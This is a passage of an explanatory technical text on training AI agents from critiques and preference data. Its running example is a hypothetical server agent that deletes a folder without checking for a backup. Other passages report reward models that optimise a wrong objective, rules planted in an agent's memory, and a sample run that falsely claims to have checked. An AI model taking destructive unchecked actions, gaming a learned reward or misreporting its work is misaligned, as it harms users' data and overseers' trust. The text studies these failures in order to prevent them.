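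Finally, the teacher may leave a feature unmentioned only because they didn't notice it. Suppose turning off the confirmation prompt was also wrong, but the teacher mentioned only the backup check. The preferred run then has the prompt turned off in half of the 2,048 comparisons created by swapping, so the learner concludes that the prompt doesn't matter. If each of the 11 unmentioned features had just a 2% chance of mattering, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of them did. Discriminative feature feedback is safer here because it ignores unmentioned features for the time being without creating evidence that they don't matter, and the teacher can still name them after a later mistake.

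### A form for a faulty step

The following form takes these problems into account. The answers are for step 7 of the server run.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Which step is at fault? | 7 |
| 2. What is the most similar step that would have been acceptable? | Confirm that a backup exists, then delete the same folder with the prompt on |
| 3. Which feature makes the step bad? ("Don't know" is allowed.) | No backup check |
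| 4. What in the record shows whether a step has this feature? | No earlier command looks for a copy of the folder |
| 5. If the acceptable step had this feature and were otherwise unchanged, would it be bad? | Yes |
| 6. Does each other feature of the faulty step matter? (Yes, no, not considered) | Whole folder: no. Prompt turned off: not considered |
| 7. What is the answer to question 3 based on? (Written rule, replay, own judgement) | Written rule |

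Letting people answer "don't know" is useful because a guess can be worse than no answer. In one simulation by Basu and colleagues, the learner assigned a probability of about 0.6 to nearly correct weights when people had to answer every feature question, and about 0.8 when they could skip questions they were unsure about.

Question 5 helps to expose proxies. An annotator who had named the disabled prompt as the fault would have to consider a step that confirms a backup and then deletes the folder with the prompt still off. If that step seems acceptable, the disabled prompt was not what made the example bad. The annotator can still be wrong about this, so a replay is a better test whenever the fault lies in the harm a step caused.

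Question 6 limits what the learner may infer from the annotator's silence. The learner can create a comparison that changes the size of the deletion, because the annotator has said that size doesn't matter, but it should leave the prompt unchanged. The form doesn't record how general the named feature should be. It also doesn't record reasons too complicated to express as a single feature, so the annotator needs free text for those.

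## Written critiques of failed runs

A **critique** is a written comment on a failed attempt. Most reviewers write critiques in their own words, and few will fill in a form for every faulty step. Language models can both write critiques and act on them. A critique can convey where the fault lies, why it is a fault and what the agent should have done instead, but many leave out at least one of these.

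The table shows what five critiques of the deleted folder would exclude. The counts start from the 16,380 rules that fit both original runs, and rest on the assumption that a critique that names step 7 places the whole difference between the runs in that step.

| Critique | What it conveys | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| "The clean-up went badly. Be more careful." | None of the three | 16,380 |
| "Step 7 was wrong." | Location | 28 |
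| "Step 7 was wrong. Confirm that a backup exists, then delete the files one at a time with the prompt on." | Location, replacement | 28 |
| "Step 7 was wrong. Confirm that a backup exists, then give the same command." | Location, replacement | 16 |
| "Step 7 was wrong because you hadn't checked for a backup." | Location, reason | 4 |

The longer replacement excludes no further rules because it changes all three features of the step. An agent could follow it and save the data without learning which part mattered. The shorter replacement changes only the backup check, so any rule that allows it must include the missing check. That leaves 4 of the 7 combinations of features, each with four possible scopes, for a total of 16 rules. If the critique also names the reason, only four rules remain, and they differ only in scope.

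Language models also seem to need an explanation of the error. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) examined how likely a model was to write words such as "Wait" or "However" just after a mistake in its own reasoning. When the researchers showed the model a correct solution, these words were no more likely there than at control positions. When they told it what was wrong, the words appeared at two to three times the control rate on every task. The researchers also separated the part of a critique that quotes the error from the part that explains it, and found that correction depended on the explanation. These words show only that a model is reconsidering, and it could still reconsider badly.

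### Critiques in the context of a retry

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by when language takes effect. Language can define the task beforehand, guide the agent while it works, or change the model through training. Guidance during the work normally lasts for one attempt, while training affects everything the model does later. The paper also orders the training methods by how much of the wording they keep. Some keep the whole critique, others use it to filter examples or turn it into step scores, and those that keep the least reduce a comparison between two answers to a single number.

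The best-known method for retries is Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Reflexion gives one language model several roles by changing the prompt. The model attempts the task, evaluates the result and writes a reflection on what went wrong. It reads this reflection before its next attempt, and its parameters never change. According to Tayal and colleagues, Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

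Current agents may benefit less from an instruction to reflect, because they often check their own work unprompted. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested the effect of telling a coding agent to reflect on its files before running an engineering simulation. The agent completed 106 of 110 tasks with or without the instruction. The test could hardly have shown a benefit, because only four failures were left to prevent. The agent was also reviewing its own plan, and it can do without that more easily than without an outside explanation of a failure.

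The server agent can retry only if somebody restores the folder first. The critique would also have to reach the agent again on the next server, so it must be either stored in memory or trained into the model.

### Training on the corrected answer

A trainer can let the model revise its answer after reading the critique, then train it to give the revised answer without the critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) does this in four stages:

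1. The model answers a question.
2. It receives written feedback on the answer.
3. It answers again with the question, its first answer and the feedback in view.
4. Training makes the second answer more likely when the model sees only the question.

The model must therefore already be able to use the feedback, and training makes the feedback unnecessary. But what the model learns to write doesn't include the reason for the correction. If the server agent responds to "no backup check" by checking for a backup, deleting files one at a time and keeping the prompt on, training reinforces all three changes equally, because the revised run doesn't show that the critique was only about the backup check.

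### Keeping the critique as a condition

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the critique in the training data. They object that numerical rewards lose too much, since an answer that is correct but repetitive and one that is compact but full of typing errors might both score 0.8. Their **feedback-conditional policy** learns which responses go with which feedback:

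π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

Here x is the instruction, o is the response and c is the feedback. π_ref is the model before training, and p(c | x, o) is the probability that response o to instruction x receives feedback c. The researchers collect responses and the feedback they received, put the feedback before each instruction, and train the model to reproduce the response. Failed runs stay in the data, labelled with their criticism. When using the trained model, the user puts the feedback they want the response to earn before the instruction.

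In the earlier example, the server agent at step 7 had an 80% chance of deleting the whole folder unchecked, a 10% chance of deleting the files one by one unchecked and a 10% chance of looking for a backup. Suppose reviewers write "no data put at risk" after 5% of the unchecked deletions and 90% of the backup checks. Multiplying each action's probability by its comment rate gives weights of 0.04, 0.005 and 0.09, so an agent asked for a run that deserves this comment looks for a backup 67% of the time. If reviewers instead judge by results and write the same comment after half of the unchecked deletions, that figure falls to 17%.

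In a second stage after this training, the model produces responses conditioned on positive comments and is trained again on new feedback about those responses. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments the method matched or surpassed GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on selected good answers. It did not need an automatic checker or a way to convert comments into numbers. One weakness is that very few responses in the data may have received purely positive feedback. The researchers rely on the model to combine what it learned from mixed comments, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing although no photograph shows one. Tayal and colleagues add that models trained to respond to critiques may also learn to obey wrong ones.

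### Rewriting the instructions

GEPA edits a model's prompt without changing its parameters. A language model reads records of attempts, describes what went wrong and proposes new instructions. The system tests these and combines them with other successful versions. In the server case, the new instruction might be "Before deleting a folder, confirm that a backup exists." People can read and correct this instruction, which they can't do with a change to billions of parameters.

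*GEPA* (2025) reports that its method outperformed GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks, and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. In one comparison, GRPO used 24,000 attempts. The reduction is plausible, because a single record can suggest a complete rule, whereas GRPO has to infer it from many small changes in probability. But GEPA also searches through many prompts, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the critiques alone.

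### The model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use a critique to assign credit within the original attempt. Their method, SDPO, first lets the model answer normally. The same model then receives the feedback and recalculates the probability of every token in the answer it has already written. Training moves the model without feedback (the student) towards the model with feedback (the teacher). For a token a at position t, the advantage is

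A(a) = ln( π(a | x, f, text before t) / π(a | x, text before t) )

where f is the feedback. Suppose that reading "no backup check" lowers the server agent's probability of deleting the folder unchecked from 80% to 10%, and raises that of looking for a backup from 10% to 80%. Treating each action as one token, the advantages are -2.08 and +2.08. If the feedback leaves the probability of reading a log at 40%, that step gets an advantage of 0, whereas GRPO would penalise it along with the rest of the run. SDPO also adjusts alternatives that the model didn't choose. The backup check therefore gains probability directly, and the penalty can't simply push the agent towards another kind of unchecked deletion.

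Recalculating the probabilities takes much less time than generating another answer. *MulFeRL* (2026) instead has the model generate a new answer given the feedback. It uses SDPO as a baseline, with GPT-4o writing the feedback.

On competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO's gains grew with model size, presumably because larger models make better use of feedback.

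The comparison can't show how much of this came from written feedback, because SDPO gave the teacher the error message only when every attempt in a group failed. If any attempt succeeded, the teacher got that correct solution instead. In a separate test on science questions and tool use, SDPO had no written feedback and relied on successful attempts, yet it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO's lead varied widely across the ten combinations of model and subject. GRPO did better in three of them, and chemistry with one of the two models contributed about 23 of the 33 points by which SDPO led in total. On tool use, the closest of these tasks to an agent's work, SDPO was 0.8 points better with one model and 2.9 points worse with the other.

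The teacher's diagnosis may also be wrong. If the only feedback on the server run is the error message from step 9, the teacher may lower the probability of restarting the program and leave the probability of the deletion unchanged. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* gives some reason for optimism, since training on the model's own critiques produced most of the improvement over GRPO that critiques from a better-informed source did. But it tested reasoning problems, where the critic can check the steps by working through them again.

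### Advice about a single step

A critic who blames a single step makes a testable claim. *DoVer* (2025) treats every diagnosis as a hypothesis, edits the message, plan or tool call that it blames, and runs the system again. *AgentDebug* (ICML 2026) looks for the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. Its repository, *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* by ulab-uiuc, contains 200 annotated failures from web research, online shopping and household tasks in a text game. The method identified the faulty step with 17% higher accuracy than the best competitor, and its feedback improved task success by a relative 26%, which would raise a 40% success rate to about 50%. That improvement combines the effects of the diagnosis, the advice and the new attempt.

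Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, wanted a web-research agent to use new visual tools, which it tended to neglect in favour of familiar ones. A teacher model reads a complete failed run and picks a step where a different decision could have changed the course of the task. In a separate request, the teacher rewrites the agent's reasoning and action at that step, seeing only what the agent knew at the time so that it can't include the answer. The agent then continues from the rewritten step. The table gives the percentage of runs that then succeeded, out of 100 failed runs of each kind.

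| Agent continued from | Textual search | Visual search |
|---|---|---|
| The original context | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-5's replacement | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro's replacement | 9 | 23 |

The first row is the control for spontaneous recovery. With so few runs, only the increase from 11% to 23% is hard to attribute to chance.

For training, Liu and colleagues kept a replacement if the agent succeeded in at least one of three continuations and a judge agreed that the replacement had helped. About 34% of the replacements passed the first test and 32% passed both. The filter is probably too lenient, because at the recovery rates in the first row, up to 12% of useless replacements for textual search and up to 30% of those for visual search would pass the first test by luck. The judge removed only one in twenty of all the replacements that passed that test.

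The filter still helps, because training on untested replacements gave poor results, especially in textual search. Liu and colleagues trained the agent on the replacement step alone, with the earlier steps as context, and then used GRPO. The agent solved 28.8% of 500 visual search tasks, compared with 21.6% after GRPO alone and 16.6% with the new tools but no further training. On the other two benchmarks, which have 165 and 200 tasks, it gained about four points over GRPO alone, which could be noise.

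The teacher chose steps based on how they influenced what followed, which rescued more runs than choosing the first error, the last error or a random step. But an influential step may not have violated any norm.

### Keeping only the diagnoses that work

With robots, a sensible decision can fail because the gripper slips. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fails to grasp an object and then orders the robot to place it, as though the grasp had worked. The grasp failed physically, but the faulty decision was the order to place the object. A critic who blamed the grasp would teach the agent to avoid a correct action.

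MAGMA-GEN handles such failures as follows:

1. A language model acting as coach reads the failed section, with access to the task's current rules, and names an early decision that was probably wrong.
2. It proposes a replacement for that decision, or a recovery action to insert after it.
3. The simulator returns to the same state, carries out the proposal and lets the agent continue. All the alternatives face the same random disturbances, so a proposal can't look better merely because the gripper happened to hold.
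4. For each state, the method keeps the action with the highest success rate, whether it came from the coach or from the agent, and discards the state if nothing succeeded.
5. The agent trains on the actions that remain.

Only 54.5% of the coach's 3,114 proposals passed the test, although the coach knew rules that the agent had to infer. The table shows how much the test mattered for a four-billion-parameter agent doing simulated household and warehouse tasks.

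| Training data | Recovery after a planted failure | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No coach | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Coach's proposals, untested | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| Coach's proposals, tested by re-execution | 26.3% | 16.8% |

These are averages over four repetitions of the whole procedure, and the gap between the last two rows is much larger than the variation between repetitions. Part of the gap comes from choosing the best of several actions, so it overstates the harm done by the wrong diagnoses. On a real robot, an agent trained on a larger version of the data succeeded in 15 of 30 trials and the best rival in 12. Bernat and colleagues don't claim that this result shows their agent is better.

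Re-execution tests whether the proposal works, but not whether the coach's explanation is correct, because a proposal that changes several features at once can pass for a different reason from the one the coach gave.

### Does the content of a critique matter?

When an agent succeeds after reading a critique, the cause may be the second attempt, the extra text or the prompt to think again. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested trained models on questions they had failed four times in a row. The models then solved some of these questions after reading a step-by-step critique, but also after being told only that their answer was wrong. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, so a few successes on the fifth attempt can be expected by chance.

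*ToolRM* (2025) found that a specially trained critic raised the accuracy of a small model's tool calls by 11.4 points compared with no critic. Using the same model before that training reduced the gain by only 2.0 points. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the training, though an untrained critic can also write useful comments.

A better control keeps the form of the critique but changes what it is about. In *REFLEX* (2026), a critic model sees an image of the previous attempt's behavior and advises another model on swinging up a jointed pendulum. The researchers sometimes gave the critic a blank image or one from a different attempt. All ten repetitions in each condition reached the target.

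| Image shown to the critic | Average number of model calls to reach the target |
|---|---|
| The right one | 5.5 |
| Blank | 9.5 |
| One from another attempt | 14.7 |

Progress was significantly better with the right image than with either alternative. The mismatched critique appeared to do worse than the empty one, but the difference is uncertain because the standard errors were 2.6 and 4.4 calls.

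Small programming models seem to gain little from seeing their own failed program without a critique. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports that showing them the program and asking for another try was not reliably better than starting afresh, and did somewhat worse in the pooled results. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which fixed its analysis in advance, found no benefit from the content of the feedback. Feedback with the usual layout but no content scored 12, and feedback with the content scored 10. The small models in that test may have been too weak to use an explanation, so the result shouldn't be applied to large models without a new test.

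A critique can even encourage the fault in small agents. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents that repeat a tool call that has just failed. When the researchers replaced the failed call in the record with a different failed call, most of the increase in the original call's probability disappeared. The agents were evidently copying text from the record despite the error message next to it. A critique that quotes the bad command to locate the fault may have the same effect. For a small model, it is probably safer to write "you deleted the folder without checking for a backup" than to reproduce the command.

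Anyone who can replay a failed run can test a critique by continuing the run under four conditions: with no critique, with the real critique, with a critique of similar length from another failure, and with the real critique changed to name the wrong step. If all three critiques raise the success rate equally, the explanation isn't responsible for the improvement. This test needs more repetitions than people tend to run. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 30% requires about 90 continuations per condition.

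### Wrong lessons in memory

A wrong critique used for a single retry wastes one attempt, but one stored in an agent's memory can affect every later task that resembles the first. Tayal and colleagues describe systems that store reflections as written, others that extract general lessons from pairs of successes and failures, and others that save working procedures as code. They warn that poor memories spread mistakes and that correct ones go out of date. An attacker who can write to the memory can also plant a harmful lesson.

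Even accurate evidence doesn't prevent this, because the model can misjudge what caused the error it reports. Suppose the server agent concludes from step 9 that it should "stop all dependent programs before cleaning up, to avoid errors". The advice is fluent, refers to a real event and would have prevented the error message. On the next server, the agent stops the programs and again deletes a folder without a backup, but this time there is no error message to expose the fault.

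*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted three wrong rules in the playbook of a four-billion-parameter agent. A rule to round results to the nearest ten cut its arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%, and a rule to write counts in words cut its counting accuracy from 90% to 0%. The agent ignored the third rule, about answers to navigation questions, so that rule caused no failures. A review of failed runs could never find such a rule, though another model given the same playbook might obey it. The agent's own model then revises the playbook after seeing either one failure, the name of a weak category, or no evidence. This makes it possible to check whether the evidence leads the model to the harmful rule.

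A memory that keeps a lesson whenever the next attempt succeeds will collect useless lessons. If the agent succeeds half the time without help, half of the useless lessons will survive one test and an eighth will survive three. A lesson that raises the success rate to 90% has a 73% chance of surviving three. Comparing attempts with and without the lesson is more reliable, particularly on tasks where success is already common. The memory should also keep the run that each lesson came from, since a reader can't tell from "stop all dependent programs" that the lesson began with a deleted folder.

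## Preferred and rejected answers that differ in many ways

Unlike critiques, much human feedback on language models is a choice without reasons, in which an annotator reads a request and two answers and picks the better one. This **preference data** records the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Like a near miss, the rejected answer is a negative example paired with an acceptable one, but the two answers may differ in facts, tone, length and layout all at once.

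### From choices to scores

To train a reward model to score whole answers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) - r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^-d). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

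Suppose annotators compare runs of the server agent, and the score is a weighted sum of two features: whether the agent checked for a backup, and how long its final report is. In every pair so far, the preferred run exceeds the rejected one by 1 on both features. The table shows how likely an annotator is to pick the first run of a pair under three sets of weights.

| Weights (check, length) | First run has the check and the longer report | First run has the check, second has the longer report | Runs differ only in length, first is longer |
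|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The existing pairs, in the second column, can't distinguish the three sets of weights. Any weights that add up to 2 predict 0.88, even (5, -3), so more pairs of the same kind would not help. The three predictions do differ for a pair in which the features oppose each other, though one label is weak evidence. If the three were equally likely before and the annotator picks the run with the check, their probabilities become 59% for (2, 0), 8% for (0, 2) and 33% for (1, 1). If the annotator picks the run with the check in nine of ten opposing pairs, (2, 0) becomes 39 times as likely as (1, 1).

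DPO, which trains a language model directly on such pairs, has the same ambiguity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give its score for answer y to request x as

r(y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

This formula is the progress advantage applied to a whole answer, where π is the model in training and β is a scaling factor. The loss for a pair is -ln σ(r(preferred) - r(rejected)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the language model's own probabilities as scores.

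With β = 0.1, a lead of 2 points requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If both answers are 400 tokens long, the model can do this with small changes, making each token of the preferred answer 2.5% more likely and each token of the rejected one 2.5% less likely. The loss falls by the same amount whether those tokens contain the backup check or the bullet points.

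### High accuracy and useless behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much harm this ambiguity can do. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, and a program labelled 52,326 pairs of runs using that reward. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a robot to maximise the reward model's score.

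| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models also scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task), so the robots had successfully optimised the wrong objective. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training pairs, and the learned score included a small bonus for it.

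A small bonus hardly affects accuracy on ordinary pairs. Suppose a score gains 0.01 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the training runs stay below 5, speed adds less than 0.05 points and rarely changes which run scores higher. But a robot that reaches a speed of 500 gains 5 points, which may be more than it would get for reaching the target. Optimisation selects for such behaviour, and the new test pairs contained none of it.

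In the feeding task, the model selected a relevant feature, the distance between spoon and mouth, but used it wrongly. In nearly all training runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the signed distance predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. As a result, the robot learned to push the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

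- **Irrelevant features:** Removing them greatly improved the reaching task, and the more of them remained, the worse the robot did. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was a relevant one.
- **Noisy labels:** Several kinds of noise, including random reversal of 10% of the labels, left test accuracy high while performance collapsed. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.
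- **Missing features:** In a separate comparison on the feeding task, hiding the position of the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.
- **Complicated features:** In the scratching task, more data, a larger model and perfect labels all failed to help. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

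Larger reward models did not reliably do better. The last two findings are another reason to record explicitly whether the server agent checked for a backup.

### Choosing more revealing comparisons

If the revealing pairs are rare, a learner can query for them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds in which an irrelevant feature accompanies success. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success in the training data, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

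The proposed remedy, IMPEC, repeatedly selects the run whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty about the reward. People compare this run with a few runs from a ranked list until its place is clear, and the program infers a preference between it and every other run on the list. Adding a 30th run takes about five comparisons and produces 29 labels.

With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with lava and from 3.5 to 7.2 in a harder version. No method did well in a task about finding the right door. Each result rests on five repetitions, and the p-values range from 0.01 to 0.37. In a larger test, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 for ordinary training (p = 0.08). Selecting informative pairs without the ordered list also failed 6 times, so better pairs alone were not enough. In one test, ordinary training needed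 ten times as many pairs to become as consistent as IMPEC.

Chen and colleagues kept the labels fairly clean but say noise is a likely weakness. A wrong answer to the first of those five comparisons can put the new run in the wrong half of the list and create up to 15 false labels.

### Length and style in language-model data

Length is the best-known irrelevant feature of written answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites Singhal and colleagues (2024) for the finding that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they help. Counting characters is enough to measure this bias, and the paper measures other stylistic biases by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers.

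By 2026 the bias toward long answers had reversed in several leading reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five models on school mathematics questions. It compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, then with a wordier version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. A model that scored answers only on correctness would choose the right answer equally often in both cases. An older model chose it much more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove this bias, chose it less often when it was long, and in some cases gave a short wrong answer the higher score.

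Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressing uncertainty. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the admission. The researchers reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing one direction from a model's internal activations, but this worked much less well for flattery and for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models.

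Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points from its reward per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident and less accurate on open questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. One plausible reason is that expressing caution makes an answer longer. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points.

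Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. The evaluator has to examine what the model writes after training and track features besides the corrected one. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it succeeded.

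Opposing pairs are useful for testing as well as training, and some already exist in ordinary data. *BiasReducer* (2026) searches 140,000 human comparisons for pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will rank these pairs incorrectly.

### Finding out what annotators rewarded

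All these tests start from a suspected feature. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features without such a list:

1. They convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using about 4 out of 32 learned features, finds the ways in which paired answers typically differ.
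3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. The researchers keep the description only if it predicts where the feature occurs in other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first three steps don't use the annotators' choices. They show which preferences the reward model could learn from the data, since labels give no information about a feature that never differs within a pair. For example, if none of the runs check for a backup, the reward model can't learn that checking is good.

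| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | refuses the request | -31 points |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | -34 points |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | -14 points |

Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as politically left or centre, and the examples suggest that they rejected the answers mentioning sustainability because it had nothing to do with the request. A reward model could wrongly attribute the rejections to the topic itself and learn to penalise it even when somebody asks about it.

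The refusals in LMArena are a different problem, because many of them correctly declined harmful requests and the annotators chose the harmful answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, which required someone to decide that the annotators were wrong. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. Guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

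With only these few features per pair, the method achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In a dataset where annotators had written their reasons, at least one active feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The effects are correlations, so a feature associated with preferred answers may only accompany the one that annotators cared about. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because the numerical representation is unlikely to capture correctness.

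### Editing only the offending part

Someone who can create new pairs can remove most of the ambiguity beforehand. CLAIR, a method from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, uses an answer from the model in training as the rejected answer and a stronger model's minimal revision of it as the preferred one. In DPO, everything before the first edit then cancels out, because both answers contain the same tokens in the same context. If two of the server agent's runs are identical through step 6, steps 1 to 6 receive no credit or blame.

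The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs made from the same 32,000 requests. The table shows the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints. The average change over all 18 is in brackets. APO-zero, their alternative to DPO, explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | DPO | APO-zero |
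|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision by a stronger model | Model's own | 43% | +0.6 (-1.7) | +7.7 (+2.9) |
| Model's own, chosen by a judge | Model's own | 39% | +4.0 (+0.6) | +4.7 (0.0) |
| Another model's, chosen by a judge | Another model's | 18% | +1.1 (-0.7) | +0.8 (-2.0) |
| Stronger model's, written from scratch | Model's own | 24% | -5.0 (-6.9) | -1.7 (-2.7) |

Comparing the first and last rows shows the value of controlled differences. The same stronger model supplied the preferred answers in both, but its unrevised answers made the trained model worse under either method. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results in every row. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the best result came from training the model on its own judged answers.

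Minimal revisions also helped little with DPO. This may be due to likelihood displacement, which very similar pairs are prone to, but DPO did even worse on the less similar pairs in the last row. The safest conclusion is that closely matched pairs need a training method that directly controls the preferred answer's probability.

The revisions changed more than the name suggests. In one published example, the reviser corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, but also praised the city's culinary reputation and lengthened the conclusion. Training on the revisions with DPO made the model's answers 966 characters longer on average, and training with APO-zero made them 520 characters longer. When the same reviser has edited every preferred answer, its habits also distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A simple precaution is to have it rewrite the rejected answers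 too, with instructions to leave the fault in place.

If a reviser edits an agent's record by adding "I have confirmed that a backup exists" to its text, the learner may reward the sentence instead of the check. A replay that actually runs the check puts a real command and its result in the preferred run.

### Balancing the irrelevant features

Existing pairs may need only different weights. If the preferred answer is longer in 80 of 100 pairs, counting each of the other 20 pairs four times removes the overall advantage of length. The cost is statistical. With a share p of pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, N reweighted pairs are worth about as much as

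4p(1 - p)N

equally weighted ones. That is 64 out of 100 for p = 0.8, but only 8 out of 100 for p = 0.98, and at that point it is better to create new pairs.

The balance has to hold among close decisions as well as obvious ones, because close decisions influence the learned weights most. It should not extend to differences that matter. If complete answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs, forcing length to be neutral may also discard pairs that teach completeness.

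### Pairs that should end in a tie

A third approach shows the learner pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines such pairs with targeted edits in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should determine an answer's score, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. For the ties, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses that question, so their remaining differences should not affect the score.

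The loss for a tie is

-½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(-d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when d = 0. For two server runs that differ only in the length of the report, the weights (2, 0) reach this minimum, while (1, 1) gives 0.81 and (0, 2) gives 1.13. Ties therefore discourage the wrong weights even if nobody finds an opposing pair.

Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, using a nine-billion-parameter model that compares answers directly. Ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged. When the model scored each answer separately, however, Crome did 3.3 points worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. Every version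 of Crome trained with ties beat the version trained with targeted edits alone.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealised case, that the error grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. With five relevant features, increasing the irrelevant ones from 10 to 1,000 raises the affected term by about 60%. The proof requires edits that change one relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. The researchers note that in practice, making an answer clearer may change its length, and a paraphrase meant to change only the style may alter the content.

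The unrelated-question trick would backfire for many prohibitions. An unchecked deletion is still worse than a checked one when the agent's task was to write a report, so labelling the two as a tie would teach the reward model to ignore backup checks. For the server agent, the ties should keep the task and the checks the same and vary only the report:

| First run | Second run | Label |
|---|---|---|
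| Checks for a backup, short report | No check, short report | First is better |
| Checks for a backup, short report | No check, long report | First is better |
| Checks for a backup, says nothing about it | No check, claims to have checked | First is better |
| Checks for a backup, long report | Checks for a backup, short report | Tie |
| No check, long report | No check, short report | Tie |

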